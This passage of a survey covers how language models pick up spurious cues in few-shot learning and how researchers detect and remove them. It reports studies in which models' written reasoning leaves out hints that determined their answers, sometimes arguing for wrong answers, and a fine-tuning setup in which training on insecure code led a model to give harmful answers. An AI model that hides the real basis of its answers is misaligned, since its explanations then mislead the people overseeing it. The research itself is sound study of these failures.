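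The preference for the last label can't fully explain the effect of order. If it did, orders that end in the same label should work similarly well in different models, but Lu and colleagues found no pattern of labels that did. One order scored 88.7% with the largest GPT-2 model and 51.6% with the next largest. The rank correlation of the 24 orders between the GPT-3 models with 2.7 billion and 175 billion parameters was only 0.05. Calibration raised accuracy but left a large variance, so order seems to do more than create a constant bias toward particular labels.

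Without labelled data for choosing an order, Lu and colleagues had each model write its own unlabelled test texts and preferred the orders that produced the most even mix of answers. They measured evenness by entropy:

entropy = −Σ (share of answers with label *y*) × log(share of answers with label *y*)

An even split between two predicted labels has an entropy of 0.69 nats, and a split of 95 to 5 has an entropy of 0.20. Choosing the four orders with the highest entropy raised the largest GPT-2 model's average accuracy on film reviews from 66.8% to 81.8%. The method suits tasks with equally common labels, but it can't detect a shortcut, because a model that relies on exclamation marks will also predict an even mix if half the texts have one.

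### Colons, capitals and spaces

*Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design* (Sclar, Choi and colleagues, 2023) kept the demonstrations and their order fixed and changed only the format, such as the spacing, the capitalization or the punctuation between a field's name and its text. It tested ten random formats on each of 53 tasks and measured the gap in accuracy between the best and worst formats. The median gap was 7.5 percentage points, and the largest, for LLaMA-2-13B, was 76. Larger models, more demonstrations and instruction training didn't remove the effect.

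In one task with four possible answers, removing the colons after "passage" and "answer" raised accuracy from 4.3% to 82.6%. Random guessing would score 25%, so it can't explain the 4.3%, but a model could score that low by answering with a rare category almost every time.

Differences of this size can change which model looks better. When LLaMA-2-13B or LLaMA-2-70B led by at least 2 points in one format, the other led by at least 2 points in another format 14% of the time. In most of these reversals, both leads were statistically significant.

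Sclar and colleagues also tested two models with 320 formats. The median gap between the best and worst format was 17.1 points for LLaMA-2-70B and 6.4 for GPT-3.5. These figures aren't comparable with the 7.5 above, because adding formats can widen this gap but never narrow it.

Some of this sensitivity comes from how researchers score the answers. If a program accepts only answers that begin with "positive", it will count "The review is positive" as wrong. When Sclar and colleagues scored answers by matching their first words, 24% of single format changes moved accuracy by at least 5 points, compared with 11% when they checked which answer the model assigned the highest probability.

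Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, criticised both kinds of scoring after testing seven models, including some from the GPT and Gemini families, with 12 templates on six benchmarks. They attribute much of the reported sensitivity to scoring that misses correct answers when they are worded differently, and conclude that modern models are more robust than researchers had believed. *Format Sensitivity Index* (2026) similarly found, in 140,000 answers from four models under five output formats, that accuracy depended strongly on whether a program could read the answer. An unreadable answer is still a failure for someone whose software has to process it, but it isn't evidence that the model failed to learn the task.

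### Does the problem disappear when a model masters the task?

Ashury-Tahan, Gera and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness as an Emergent Property of Task Performance*, argue that sensitivity to a prompt's form mostly reflects how hard the task is for the model. They tested nine open models on 100 items from each of six datasets, ranging from film reviews to graduate-level science questions. They presented each item in 24 versions, combining two paraphrases, two or four demonstrations, three levels of noise (none, odd characters in place of spaces, or random strings around the prompt) and two settings for the randomness of the model's output. They counted an item as robust if the model gave the same answer in all 24.

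On film reviews, the models were 95% to 97% accurate, and 81% to 94% of the items were robust. Across all models and datasets, accuracy accounted for 92.4% of the variance in robustness. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues conclude that robustness emerges once a model masters a task, and that researchers may need to focus less on measuring it separately.

The older results on order fit this pattern. In Lu and colleagues' experiments, the largest GPT-3 model averaged 93.9% on film reviews, with a standard deviation of 0.6 points, and 71.2% on telling subjective from objective sentences, with a standard deviation of 7.3. But part of the pattern is arithmetic, because if every format gives at least 95% accuracy, no two formats can differ by more than 5 points.

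The correlation also doesn't show that mastery causes robustness. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues averaged accuracy over the same 24 versions that they used to measure robustness. A model whose answer to an item changes between versions must be wrong in some of them, so instability lowers accuracy directly.

Their comparison with chance is also a fairly weak test, because it assumes that errors fall at random across versions, when some items are hard in every version. Under that assumption, a model that is right 97% of the time would get an item right in all 24 versions with probability 0.97²⁴, or 48%. The models were far more consistent than this, but a model that always misjudged the same three reviews out of 100 would be perfectly robust.

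Some of their own results show that accuracy isn't enough to predict robustness. Two OpenAI models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, were both about 94% accurate on a set of yes/no questions, but gpt-oss-120b answered 78% of them consistently and gpt-oss-20b only 56%. A separate benchmark of questions about financial tables scores robustness by how little a model's results vary, so a model that nearly always fails scores well. Llama 3.1 8B had the lowest accuracy of the 14 models tested, 4%, and the highest robustness score, 0.63.

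The argument is a useful rule of thumb. If a model already does a task almost perfectly, paraphrasing the prompt probably won't matter much. But few-shot learning is most useful for tasks the model hasn't mastered, and robustness on those tasks is low in the same data. Robustness also doesn't mean that the model uses the intended feature, since a model that relies on exclamation marks will give the same answer however the instruction is worded.

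### Order and format in recent models

Several other studies from 2025 and 2026 suggest that sensitivity has declined on some tasks without disappearing. *On the Brittleness of LLMs* (2025) asked seven models elementary questions, such as whether "North" is in a list of four directions. Accuracy was fairly high, but in one group of prompts, no wording led all seven models to answer every question correctly, and the models failed on different wordings. That is a strict standard, but the questions were very easy. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) compared 50 open models and concluded that several factors influence their sensitivity, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that task difficulty explains nearly all of it.

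Ashury-Tahan and colleagues didn't vary the order of the demonstrations, but *Order Matters* (2025) reports that reordering the same demonstrations changed the results about as much as choosing different ones. The tests covered GPT-5-nano, a small OpenAI model, and open models with up to 27 billion parameters.

Adding demonstrations doesn't always make a model less sensitive to their order. *Many-Shot CoT-ICL* (2026) put each set of demonstrations in five random orders. On tasks that didn't require reasoning, the order made little difference to a Qwen2.5 model with 14 billion parameters. But when a Qwen3 model of the same size was given worked solutions to reasoning problems, its accuracy varied more with the order as the number of solutions grew.

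Averages can hide these effects. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) found that reordering 12 demonstrations left the model's average preference for the right answer unchanged, but changed the odds of that answer by a factor of more than 2.7 on half of the prompts. Some parts of the network biased the model towards recent demonstrations, and others counteracted this bias. Disabling the counteracting parts brought back the bias towards the last label.

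These results come mostly from small and medium-sized models, so they aren't a reliable guide to the largest commercial models of 2026.

### How to detect skew

The easiest check for label bias is to count how often the model gives each label. If the model calls 150 of 200 test reviews positive when only half are, it leans towards "positive", and at least 50 of those answers are wrong. An even split doesn't prove that the model uses valid features, since random guessing also produces one. *Beyond Performance* (2024) therefore measures label bias separately from accuracy.

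Content-free inputs directly show a model's lean toward particular labels. Using several kinds is safer than relying on "N/A", and comparing them helps identify the cause of the lean. If random English words get an even split and random words from the dataset don't, the lean comes from the topic. Fei and colleagues measure this effect by adding up the absolute differences between the label probabilities for the two kinds of random words, then halving the total. In their hate speech example, if random English words had produced an exactly even split, the result would be ½ × (0.45 + 0.45), or 0.45.

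To test for order effects, a tester can run the same demonstrations in several orders, with each label last in half of them. If the share of "positive" answers rises whenever a positive review comes last, the model favours recent labels. Counting how many individual answers change is also useful, because changes in opposite directions cancel out in the average.

Swapping the meanings of arbitrary labels in half of the prompts, as in the test with four sets of labels, shows whether a model prefers a label word regardless of its meaning. Such a model will favor the same word in both halves. Arbitrary labels can also remove a bias toward one label caused by the topic, but they may make the task harder. On the hate speech tweets, GPT-J did better with "X" and "Y" than with "neutral" and "hate" before calibration, but "neutral" and "hate" gave the best results after calibration with words from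 the dataset.

### Skew that looks like a shortcut

A shortcut makes a model treat two inputs differently because only one has the cue, whereas skew shifts the predictions for both in the same direction. The topic effect falls between the two because it comes from words in the input but affects most texts in a dataset. Fei and colleagues note that hate speech datasets may contain many harmless texts that look hateful. A model that mislabels these texts because of individual words is also taking a shortcut.

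When a test set has unequal numbers of each label, skew toward one label can produce the same scores as a shortcut. The shortcut learner in the invented test of 1,000 reviews got 95% of the agreement cases and 20% of the conflict cases right. If 855 of the 900 agreement cases and 20 of the 100 conflict cases were positive, a model that answered "positive" to everything would get the same two scores while ignoring the punctuation. Accuracy far below 50% on conflict cases is therefore evidence of a shortcut only if the labels among those cases are balanced or the tester has ruled out skew.

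The share of reviews that a model calls positive, in all four combinations of opinion and punctuation, separates the possibilities. These are invented figures for four models:

| | Liked, "!" | Liked, full stop | Disliked, "!" | Disliked, full stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judges the opinion | 90% | 90% | 10% | 10% |
| Follows the exclamation mark | 90% | 10% | 90% | 10% |
| Leans towards "positive" whatever the review | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% |
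| Judges the opinion but leans towards "positive" | 99% | 99% | 50% | 50% |

If every test review ended in an exclamation mark, the model that follows the mark and the model that always leans towards "positive" would give identical results. HANS has the same problem. Adding reviews that end in a full stop makes it possible to tell the two models apart. Among reviews with the same opinion, the exclamation mark changes the share of positive answers by 80 percentage points in the model that follows it and has no effect in the model that leans towards "positive".

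## Evidence from inside the model and from its written reasoning

Comparing reviews with and without an exclamation mark reveals a shortcut only if the tester already suspects that exclamation marks matter. Evidence from inside the model could in principle reveal a cue that nobody suspects, or show which of two rules produced an answer when both would give the same answer. Researchers have looked for such evidence in the words that most affect an answer, the model's activations, and the reasoning the model writes before answering.

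### Scoring the words that mattered

An attribution method gives each part of an input a score for how much it affected the model's answer. One of the simplest methods uses gradients. A language model represents each word as a list of numbers, called its embedding. The gradient for a word is another list, which records how fast the model's score for its answer would change if each of those numbers changed slightly. If **g** is the gradient and **x** is the embedding, there are several ways to get a single score for the word:

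- length: √(g₁² + g₂² + …)
- average: (g₁ + g₂ + …) ÷ number of entries
- gradient times input: g₁x₁ + g₂x₂ + …

The choice of score can change whether a word appears to matter. If a word has the gradient (3, −3) and the embedding (1, 1), the gradient's length is 4.2, which suggests that the word matters a lot. But the other two scores are zero because the positive and negative parts cancel out.

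Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, planted cues in texts to test which methods find shortcuts. They used short film reviews, long film reviews and online comments labelled for toxicity. They added invented tokens to copies of some texts and let the tokens decide the label. In the simplest case, a single token decided it. In a harder case, the token counted only if a second invented token also appeared. In another, the order of two tokens decided the label.

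Classifiers trained on this data were right nearly 100% of the time on texts where only the tokens predicted the label, while classifiers trained on the original data were right 50% of the time. The researchers therefore knew which words had decided the answers, and could check whether each method ranked those words highest. The table shows the share of cue tokens that each method put at the top of its ranking, as a range over the nine combinations of dataset and cue. The LSTM is an older type of network than BERT. LIME hides random words many times, records how the answer changes, and fits a simple linear model to the results.

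| Method | BERT | LSTM |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient, length | 87–100% | 37–100% |
| Gradient, average | 34–46% | 20–60% |
| Gradient times input | 29–59% | 35–100% |
| LIME, 3,000 altered versions per text | 59–100% | 66–100% |

For BERT, the length of the gradient found at least 99% of the cue tokens in seven of the nine combinations. Some researchers had considered this score unsuitable because it can't show whether a word counts for or against a label. Bastings and colleagues explain that an earlier study found only 12% to 13% of planted cues in BERT because it used averages. Someone who sees nothing suspicious in a set of highlights may therefore have used the wrong formula. Planting a cue in the same kind of model is a sensible way to check for this, although each result in this comparison comes from a single trained model.

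Even accurate highlights show only which words influenced a model, not how it used them. Suppose a model judges that "The lawyer visited the doctors" follows from a premise because it repeats the premise's words. The highlights would fall on "lawyer", "visited" and "doctors", as they might for a model that compares the two sentences properly. Highlights could therefore expose a reliance on exclamation marks, but probably not on word overlap. For this reason, Bastings and colleagues tested only cues made of particular words.

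### Cues that nobody suspects

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested whether explanations would reveal a model's reliance on a spurious cue to someone who didn't know which cue to look for. They trained image classifiers on X-rays of hands and knees and on photographs of dogs. They added a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background to the training images of one class. They counted a model as relying on the cue if adding it to other images changed the prediction to that class more than 85% of the time. The figure was below 10% for normal models.

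When an X-ray of a hand contained the tag, the attribution maps of the models that relied on the tag mostly highlighted it. Their similarity to a map that highlights only the tag was 0.65 to 0.81, depending on the method, where 1 means identical. But the maps of the normal models scored 0.46 to 0.61, even though those models ignored the tag, so a user could easily conclude that a normal model was taking a shortcut. None of the methods reliably revealed reliance on the blur.

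When no image contained the tag, the maps from models that relied on it were only weakly similar to those from normal models for three of the four attribution methods, with scores of 0.32 to 0.42. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the maps don't reveal an unknown cue. This is reasonable because a user has no normal model to compare with and can't notice a tag that isn't in the image, but the scores alone don't establish it, since the maps evidently differed.

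The researchers also asked 200 people to rate a classifier of dog breeds from 1 (definitely don't deploy it) to 5 (definitely deploy it). One group knew about possible spurious cues and the other didn't. Participants saw only the model's predictions, or also one of three explanations: attribution maps, scores for how much the model relied on named concepts such as stripes, or the training images that had most influenced a prediction. These are the median ratings:

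| Explanation | Normal model, uninformed | Relying model, uninformed | Normal model, informed | Relying model, informed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Attribution maps | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Named concepts | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Attribution maps and scores for named concepts made uninformed participants a little more cautious about the model that relied on the cue, but not enough to reject it. Only informed participants who saw the concept scores rejected it, and those scores require someone to name the cue first. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) proposes a different way to compare kinds of explanation and more optimistically suggests that some may detect unknown cues.

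On this evidence, attribution is more useful for suggesting cues than for confirming them or ruling them out. If attribution keeps highlighting exclamation marks, a tester can remove them and see whether the answers change. UNMASK uses the same method to check cues that a language model proposes.

### Decoding a feature and showing that the model uses it

A probe, the simple classifier trained on a model's activations, can test whether the activations contain a particular feature. If a probe can tell from them whether a review ended in an exclamation mark, they contain that information. But this is expected, since the model has just read the review, and the model may not use that information to answer. The probe may also rely on a shortcut itself, like the probes trained on data in which two features always occurred together.

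To find out whether the model uses a feature, a researcher has to change the activations and see whether the answer changes. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, illustrate this with the openings "The teacher" and "The teachers". They score the model's choice of verb as

*m* = log(probability of "are") − log(probability of "is")

They then run the model on "The teacher", but replace the activation of one component with the value it has for "The teachers". The effect of the component is

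effect = *m* with the replaced activation − *m* without it

If *m* rises from −3 to 1, for instance, the effect is 4, and the component influences the choice of verb. If *m* stays at −3, replacing the component has no effect on *m* for these sentences, even if a probe can predict from it whether the noun is plural.

Interventions can also mislead. Lee and colleagues point out that changing one feature often affects several behaviours, that the same change can work on one input and fail on a similar one, and that several different features may each appear to control the same behaviour. One successful intervention is therefore weak evidence about other inputs. An intervention is more convincing if it works on many inputs and changing randomly chosen components doesn't have the same effect.

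### When one demonstration contradicts the others

*Understanding the Dynamics of Demonstration Conflict in In-Context Learning* (Jiao, Wang and Hu, 2026) used both probes and interventions to study few-shot prompting in four Qwen3 and Llama models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. One task was to work out an arithmetic operation from the demonstrations, and the other was to learn invented words, such as "blimontar glemorax" for "red hat". Without demonstrations, the models did no better than chance. The researchers then changed one demonstration so that it followed a different rule.

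Accuracy fell by 16 percentage points on average and by as much as 58. It still fell when the prompt contained seven correct demonstrations and only one changed one. In 81% of the arithmetic cases where the change made Qwen3-4B switch from a right answer to a wrong one, the model had used the operation from the changed demonstration. If one label in twenty is wrong, as in the earlier example of Bayes' rule, seven demonstrations against one should favour the majority's rule by 19⁶ to 1, about 47 million to 1. These models gave the changed demonstration far more weight than those odds justify.

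Probes detected both the correct and the misleading operation, most clearly in the early and middle layers. The researchers also asked the model to name the operation and applied the logit lens, which converts an intermediate layer's activations into the probabilities the model would give for the next word if it stopped there. With correct demonstrations, the final probabilities were 0.53 for the correct operation and zero for the misleading one. With one demonstration changed, they were 0.39 and 0.22. In both cases, both probabilities were close to zero until the late layers.

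Jiao and colleagues conclude that the models first encode both rules, then choose between them in late layers. The probe results fit this but aren't strong evidence for it, because both operations are plainly present in the prompt. The choice may also happen earlier than the logit lens indicates, since the lens detects information only once it is in the form the model uses for output.

The interventions provide better evidence. Attention heads are the components that carry information from one position in the text to another. The researchers looked for heads that were especially sensitive to the changed demonstration and disabled a few of them. Across 24 combinations of model, kind of head and number of heads, this improved accuracy by at most 11.1% relative to its level with the changed demonstration. The improvement was below 5% in 18 of the combinations and never reached 2% for Qwen3-4B.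 Disabling random heads always lowered accuracy, so the sensitive heads do contribute to the errors, but they explain only a small part of them in most models.

If every positive review in a prompt ends in an exclamation mark, probes would presumably detect both the opinion and the punctuation in the activations, but they wouldn't show which one determines the model's answer.

### Removing a cue that fits perfectly

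A researcher who wants to edit out a cue first has to find it among the activations, and individual neurons rarely have a clear meaning. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites an activation **x** as a sum of features from a large dictionary:

**x** = f₁**v**₁ + f₂**v**₂ + … + **b** + error

Each **v** is a fixed direction, each f is the strength of that feature in the current input, and **b** is a constant. Training pushes most of the strengths to zero, so only a few features describe any one input. Marks and colleagues used dictionaries with 64 features for every number in the activation. People who examined the features found them much easier to interpret than neurons.

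SHIFT, a method in the same paper, has a person remove features that shouldn't affect a classifier's answers. Marks and colleagues trained a classifier to tell professors from nurses on texts in which gender predicted the profession perfectly. They calculated which features affected its answers, had a person judge which were irrelevant to the task, and switched those off. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) gives detectors of feminine pronouns as an example of what a person might remove. The table shows how often the answers matched the profession, how often they matched the gender, and the lowest accuracy among the four combinations of profession and gender, all on a balanced test set.

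| Classifier | Matches profession | Matches gender | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| After SHIFT | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| After SHIFT and retraining | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

If the four groups are equally large, we can also calculate the accuracy on agreement and conflict cases from the first two columns. The original classifier got about 99% of agreement cases and 25% of conflict cases right. After SHIFT, it got about 93% and 85% right.

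The training data contained no conflict cases, so a person had to use their knowledge of the task to decide which feature was valid. An instruction in a prompt does something similar, but with SHIFT the person only has to recognise gender among the features, rather than think of it beforehand.

However, this result comes from one task and a language model with only 70 million parameters, and gender is an easy concept to recognise. A cue such as the house style of one website might not correspond to any feature in the dictionary. The autoencoders also failed to reproduce 1% to 15% of the variation in the activations, and a cue could remain in that part. Lee and colleagues add that the features depend on the text used to train the autoencoder. One feature for refusing requests, found in chat conversations, didn't carry over to ordinary web text.

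### Do readable features help with scarce data?

Sparse autoencoders might seem well suited to learning from few examples. One widely used autoencoder has about 131,000 features, of which about 114 are active at a time. A rarely active feature seldom matches the labels of a small sample by chance, so a probe built on such features should pick up fewer accidental cues than one built on raw activations.

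Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, tested this on 113 yes/no tasks, mainly with the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model. They built probes from the autoencoder features that differed most between the two classes in the training examples, and varied the number of training examples from 2 to 1,024. For each task, they selected the probe that did best on held-out examples, either from five ordinary kinds or from those five plus the autoencoder probes. Adding the autoencoder probes brought no meaningful average improvement at any number of training examples, although they were chosen for some tasks.

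The autoencoder probes often did worse than ordinary ones when the test texts differed from the training texts. The researchers tested this in eight tasks, for instance by changing the language of the texts or replacing historical figures with cartoon characters. One probe, meant to detect the phrase "living room", partly relied on a feature for objects in scientific experiments, which a language model ranked as the least relevant of eight. When the probe kept only the most relevant feature, its chance of ranking a text with the phrase above one without it rose by 2.4 percentage points.

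The readable features therefore made a stray cue visible but didn't keep the probe from using it. Kantamneni and colleagues also found spurious correlations in their datasets this way, then got similar results with simpler methods. This suggests that readable features alone do little to keep a probe from using stray cues, even when data is scarce. It doesn't contradict the SHIFT experiment, in which a person chose the features to remove.

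### Blocking a cue during fine-tuning

SHIFT edits a classifier after training, whereas concept ablation fine-tuning (Casademunt and colleagues, 2025) removes an unwanted concept during training. Researchers first use a sparse autoencoder or principal component analysis to identify the directions in the activations that represent the concept. They then remove these directions from the activations during fine-tuning, so the model has to fit the examples without them.

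Gilligan-Lee, Egan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning*, try to find the direction without anyone naming the concept. They first test a known problem, in which a model trained on insecure code written as if by someone malicious can start to give harmful answers to unrelated questions. The intended task is to write insecure code, and the malicious persona is a spurious cue in every example.

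The method, GRASP, assumes that the persona pushes the weights in the same direction in every example, while the varied parts of the task push in many different ones. The researchers first fine-tune a model normally. In each part of the network that changed, they find the largest single direction of change, described by two vectors **u** and **v**. They discard this model and train again from the start, removing that direction from every gradient **G**:

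new gradient = **G** − (**u**ᵀ**Gv**) **uv**ᵀ

The term in brackets measures how far the gradient would move the weights in the unwanted direction. Anything the pretrained model already had in that direction stays, which is the main difference from deleting the concept.

These results are for a model with 32 billion parameters. The misalignment figures exclude incoherent answers. The last column shows how often the model produced vulnerable code when the task called for it. Before fine-tuning, that rate was 39.9%.

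| Method | Misaligned answers to general questions | Performance on the trained task |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 4.0% | 93.9% |
| Concept ablation, principal components | 0.5% | 84.8% |
| Concept ablation, autoencoder features | 2.4% | 87.3% |
| GRASP, three passes through the data | 0.0% | 92.3% |

GRASP's advantage on the trained task depends partly on how long the model is trained, because after two passes it scored only 86.2%. In another test, fine-tuning a small model on financial advice from Reddit, mostly from right-leaning posts, raised its rate of right-leaning answers on other political topics from 34% to 47%. With GRASP, the rate rose only to 40%. But both methods made the model worse at the intended task. The quality of its financial advice fell from 1.69 out of 5 to 0.99 with GRASP and to 0.77 with ordinary fine-tuning.

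None of these tests used only a handful of examples, and GRASP looks hard to adapt to few-shot learning. One part of its estimation error shrinks with the square root of the number of examples. The Reddit dataset had 3,407 documents, so with 16 examples that part of the error would be about 15 times as large. The method also assumes that the cue changes the weights more than the task does. If a model trains on film reviews, the largest direction might represent the reviewer's opinion, and GRASP would then block the intended feature. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues recommend inspecting the direction before removing it, which again requires human judgment.

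*FiLoRA* (Chung, Han and colleagues, 2026) instead trains separate groups of weights for different kinds of evidence, such as a film's plot and its poster. An instruction then increases or decreases each group's influence. The method requires knowing the cue beforehand, because part of the training uses labels derived from it.

### Correcting answers without knowing the cue

Sakib, Zhu and Uzuner (2026), in *Trajectory-Guided Steering*, correct individual answers without changing the model's weights. They asked an 8-billion-parameter Llama model whether hospital notes showed each of 16 diseases for which the patient's gender is irrelevant. Changing one gender word altered the answer in 9.7% to 53.5% of cases, depending on the disease.

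The method uses the logit lens to compare the model's scores for "yes" and "no" at each layer. If the gap between them grows enough through the layers, the method widens it further. If an early lead for "yes" doesn't grow enough, the method shifts the scores toward "no". If the early and late layers favor different answers, it changes nothing. The method corrected 17.7% of the wrong answers and made 1.3% of the right ones wrong. For hypertension, the share of answers that depended on the gender word fell from 53.5% to 38.0%.

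That is a real improvement for a method that doesn't need to know the cue, but most of the dependence on gender remained. A behavioural test that swapped the gender word revealed how much was left, which the higher accuracy alone could not show.

### Reasoning that leaves out the cue

A model's written reasoning is much easier to read than its activations. If the reasoning gives an exclamation mark as the reason a review must be positive, the tester can investigate whether that cue affects the answer. But the reasoning may leave out whatever determined the answer.

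Turpin, Michael and colleagues (2023) showed in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* that a model's written reasoning can omit a shortcut that influenced its answer. They reordered the multiple-choice options in few-shot prompts so that the right answer to every demonstration was "(A)", then asked GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 to reason step by step about a new question. The pattern made the models more likely to choose "(A)", but their explanations didn't mention it. When "(A)" was wrong, the models often wrote plausible arguments for it. Across the study's cues, which also included a suggested answer, accuracy fell by up to 36 percentage points.

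This cue works much like the bias towards the most common label in a prompt. Counting how often the model answers "(A)" would expose it quickly, but someone reading the explanations would find a reason for each wrong answer and might never notice the pattern.

In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked the same question about models trained to reason at length. They added hints to multiple-choice questions and looked at cases where the hint changed the model's answer. On average, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39%.

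If a model has a 25% chance of mentioning a cue it used, one explanation that doesn't mention the cue is very weak evidence that the model ignored it. Suppose a tester starts with a 50% probability that the model used the cue, and the model never mentions cues it didn't use. One explanation without a mention lowers that probability only to 43%. More explanations can help. If the model used the cue in 20 answers and each explanation had an independent 25% chance of mentioning it, the chance of no mention at all would be 0.3%. But if it never mentions that kind of cue, more explanations won't show whether the model used it.

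These percentages describe models from 2023 and early 2025 and may not hold for models from late 2026. The test is easy to repeat on a new model. The tester runs each question with and without the cue, then reads the written reasoning for the answers that change. Comparing the answers shows that the cue had an effect, and the reasoning shows whether a reader could have discovered that effect.

### Training a model to ignore hints

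If a model follows hints without mentioning them, developers can train it to give the same answer with and without the hint. Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026), in *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity*, compared four versions of this training on Gemma 2 (2 billion parameters) and Llama 3.1 (8 billion). One version trains the model's output to match with and without the hint, another its activations, and a third its attention patterns. The fourth rewards the model for giving the hinted answer about as often with the hint as without it. All four versions used 1,213 training questions, each preceded by a hint such as "I believe the answer is B".

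Every version made the models follow wrong hints less often, but it also reduced how often they followed correct hints by about the same amount. The researchers tested this on questions the models got wrong without a hint, giving either the correct answer or a different wrong answer as the hint. Averaged over the two models, the drop in following correct hints differed from the drop for wrong hints by between −2 and 7 percentage points, depending on the method.

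The training objective makes this outcome likely, because the simplest way to satisfy it is to ignore the hint. The hint was also right in only 20% of the training questions, less often than a random guess among four options (25%), so training gave the models no reason to rely on it. The test is also hard, since a model that gets a question wrong without help has little basis for telling a correct hint from an incorrect one. Still, a model that ignores good and bad hints equally hasn't learned to recognise bad ones. When Gupta and colleagues made the training targets for the first method depend on whether the hint was correct, this mostly weakened the whole effect.

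Learning to ignore one hint also transferred only partly to other cues. The test included five cue types absent from training, such as demonstrations with wrong answers and demonstrations marked with a spurious square. All four methods reduced the effect of these cues less than they reduced the effect of the trained hint. In the Llama model, matching the output barely changed the effect of the untrained cues.

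The position of the hint also mattered. Activation matching removed 82% of the effect of wrong hints placed before the answer options, as in training, but only 17% of the effect of those placed after the options. The original Llama model had followed both groups of hints about equally often. An evaluation that used only wrong hints in the trained position would have missed both this weakness and the loss of correct hints.

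One apparent exception was partly due to a bias toward one answer. After training with the fourth method, the Gemma model answered "D" on 54% of questions when given no hint. A model that favors "D" seems less affected by hints for every other letter. Under a stricter count that allowed for this bias, the method removed only 10% of the effect of wrong hints at the end of the prompt.

The researchers then examined a small group of attention heads that carry the hint to the answer in the trained models. They replaced the activations of these heads with their values for the same question without a hint. This corrected 60% to 91% of the errors that hints still caused, compared with at most 12% for random heads. The training had therefore left the route from hint to answer in place. The methods that match activations or attention patterns mostly changed earlier layers, apparently weakening the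 hint before it reached these heads.

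## Control comparisons that separate genuine gains from apparent ones

Suppose a company fine-tunes a language model to sort letters, using 16 labelled examples, and the model's accuracy on a test set rises from 60% to 75%. The model may have learned the task from the examples, but the rise could also have other causes. Testing each one requires its own control, a comparison that changes only the suspected cause.

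| Possible cause of the rise | Control | Result that points to this cause |
|---|---|---|
| A spurious cue | Test on conflict cases | Accuracy there stays flat or falls |
| Extra labelled data used to choose the prompt or settings | Choose them again with the training examples alone | The gain shrinks |
| A lucky sample or random seed | Repeat with new samples and seeds | The average gain is much smaller |
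| Test items that the model saw in pretraining | Test on newly written items | The gain disappears |
| Answers in a format the scoring program can read | Give the untrained model clear format instructions | The untrained model catches up |
| Elicitation of an existing ability | Train with uninformative labels or rewards, or improve the untrained model's prompt | Much of the gain remains without informative labels |
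| Learning the task from the examples | Compare correct labels with uninformative ones, with the other causes excluded | Correct labels do clearly better |

Several causes can contribute to the same gain. If clear format instructions account for 5 points of a 15-point gain, the other 10 still need an explanation.

### Choosing a prompt without extra data

A researcher may report that a model learned from 32 examples after using thousands of others to choose the prompt or decide how long to train. Perez, Kiela and Cho (2021), in *True Few-Shot Learning with Language Models*, call this "tuned" few-shot learning. In "true" few-shot learning, the researcher makes these choices using only the few examples that the model learns from.

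They tested nine models, with 82 million to 175 billion parameters, on simple facts such as where Dante was born. Each prompt contained five examples, and each of the 41 kinds of fact had about 12 candidate wordings. They used cross-validation to choose a wording without extra data. They put four examples in the prompt, recorded the probability the model gave to the answer of the fifth, and repeated this with each example left out in turn. They also tried a related method that has the model predict each example from the ones before it.

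On average, both methods chose prompts that scored 5 to 7 points below the best ones. Their gain over an average prompt was only 20% to 40% of the gain from the best prompt. For most of the models, cross-validation beat an average prompt only 56% of the time, barely above chance. Using up to 40 examples instead of five brought no consistent improvement.

Part of the 5 to 7 points may be an artefact, because Perez and colleagues seem to have picked the best prompt by its test score. Suppose 12 prompts all have a true accuracy of 70%, and someone tests each on a different set of 100 items. The highest score will average about 77.5% by luck. If all the prompts face the same items, their errors are more alike and the effect is smaller but doesn't vanish. Anyone who reports the best of several prompts should retest it on new items.

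Extra data can also make a new method look better than an old one. ADAPET, a method for few-shot fine-tuning, had a published average of 77.3% on SuperGLUE, a set of eight language tasks. Two versions of an earlier method, PET, had published averages of 76.8% and 74.1%. When Perez and colleagues chose two of ADAPET's settings using only 32 examples, its average was 73.0% to 73.4%, slightly worse than with random settings. With the best settings it scored 77.2%, so the choice of settings explains nearly all of the drop. This doesn't prove that PET is better, because its published scores may have benefited from hidden tuning too.

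Perez and colleagues recommend counting every validation example as training data, listing all the prompts considered, and running the final test once. Few published experiments would meet this standard, but it reflects the situation of a company with only 16 labelled letters, which has no extra examples for validation.

### Lucky runs and extra attempts

Scores on small test sets can vary a lot by chance. AIME, a mathematics competition often used to test reasoning, has 30 questions a year. A model with a 20% chance of solving each question gets six right on average, with a standard deviation of 2.2 questions, or 7.3 percentage points. Two such models would differ by at least three questions, or 10 points, in about 40% of comparisons. Real questions vary in difficulty, which narrows the spread somewhat, but a 10-point gain in a single run is still weak evidence of real improvement.

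Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025) repeated evaluations on reasoning benchmarks with several random seeds, the numbers that determine a program's random choices, and kept the settings and the number of attempts equal. *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Tu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reports that several prominent gains shrank or disappeared under these conditions.

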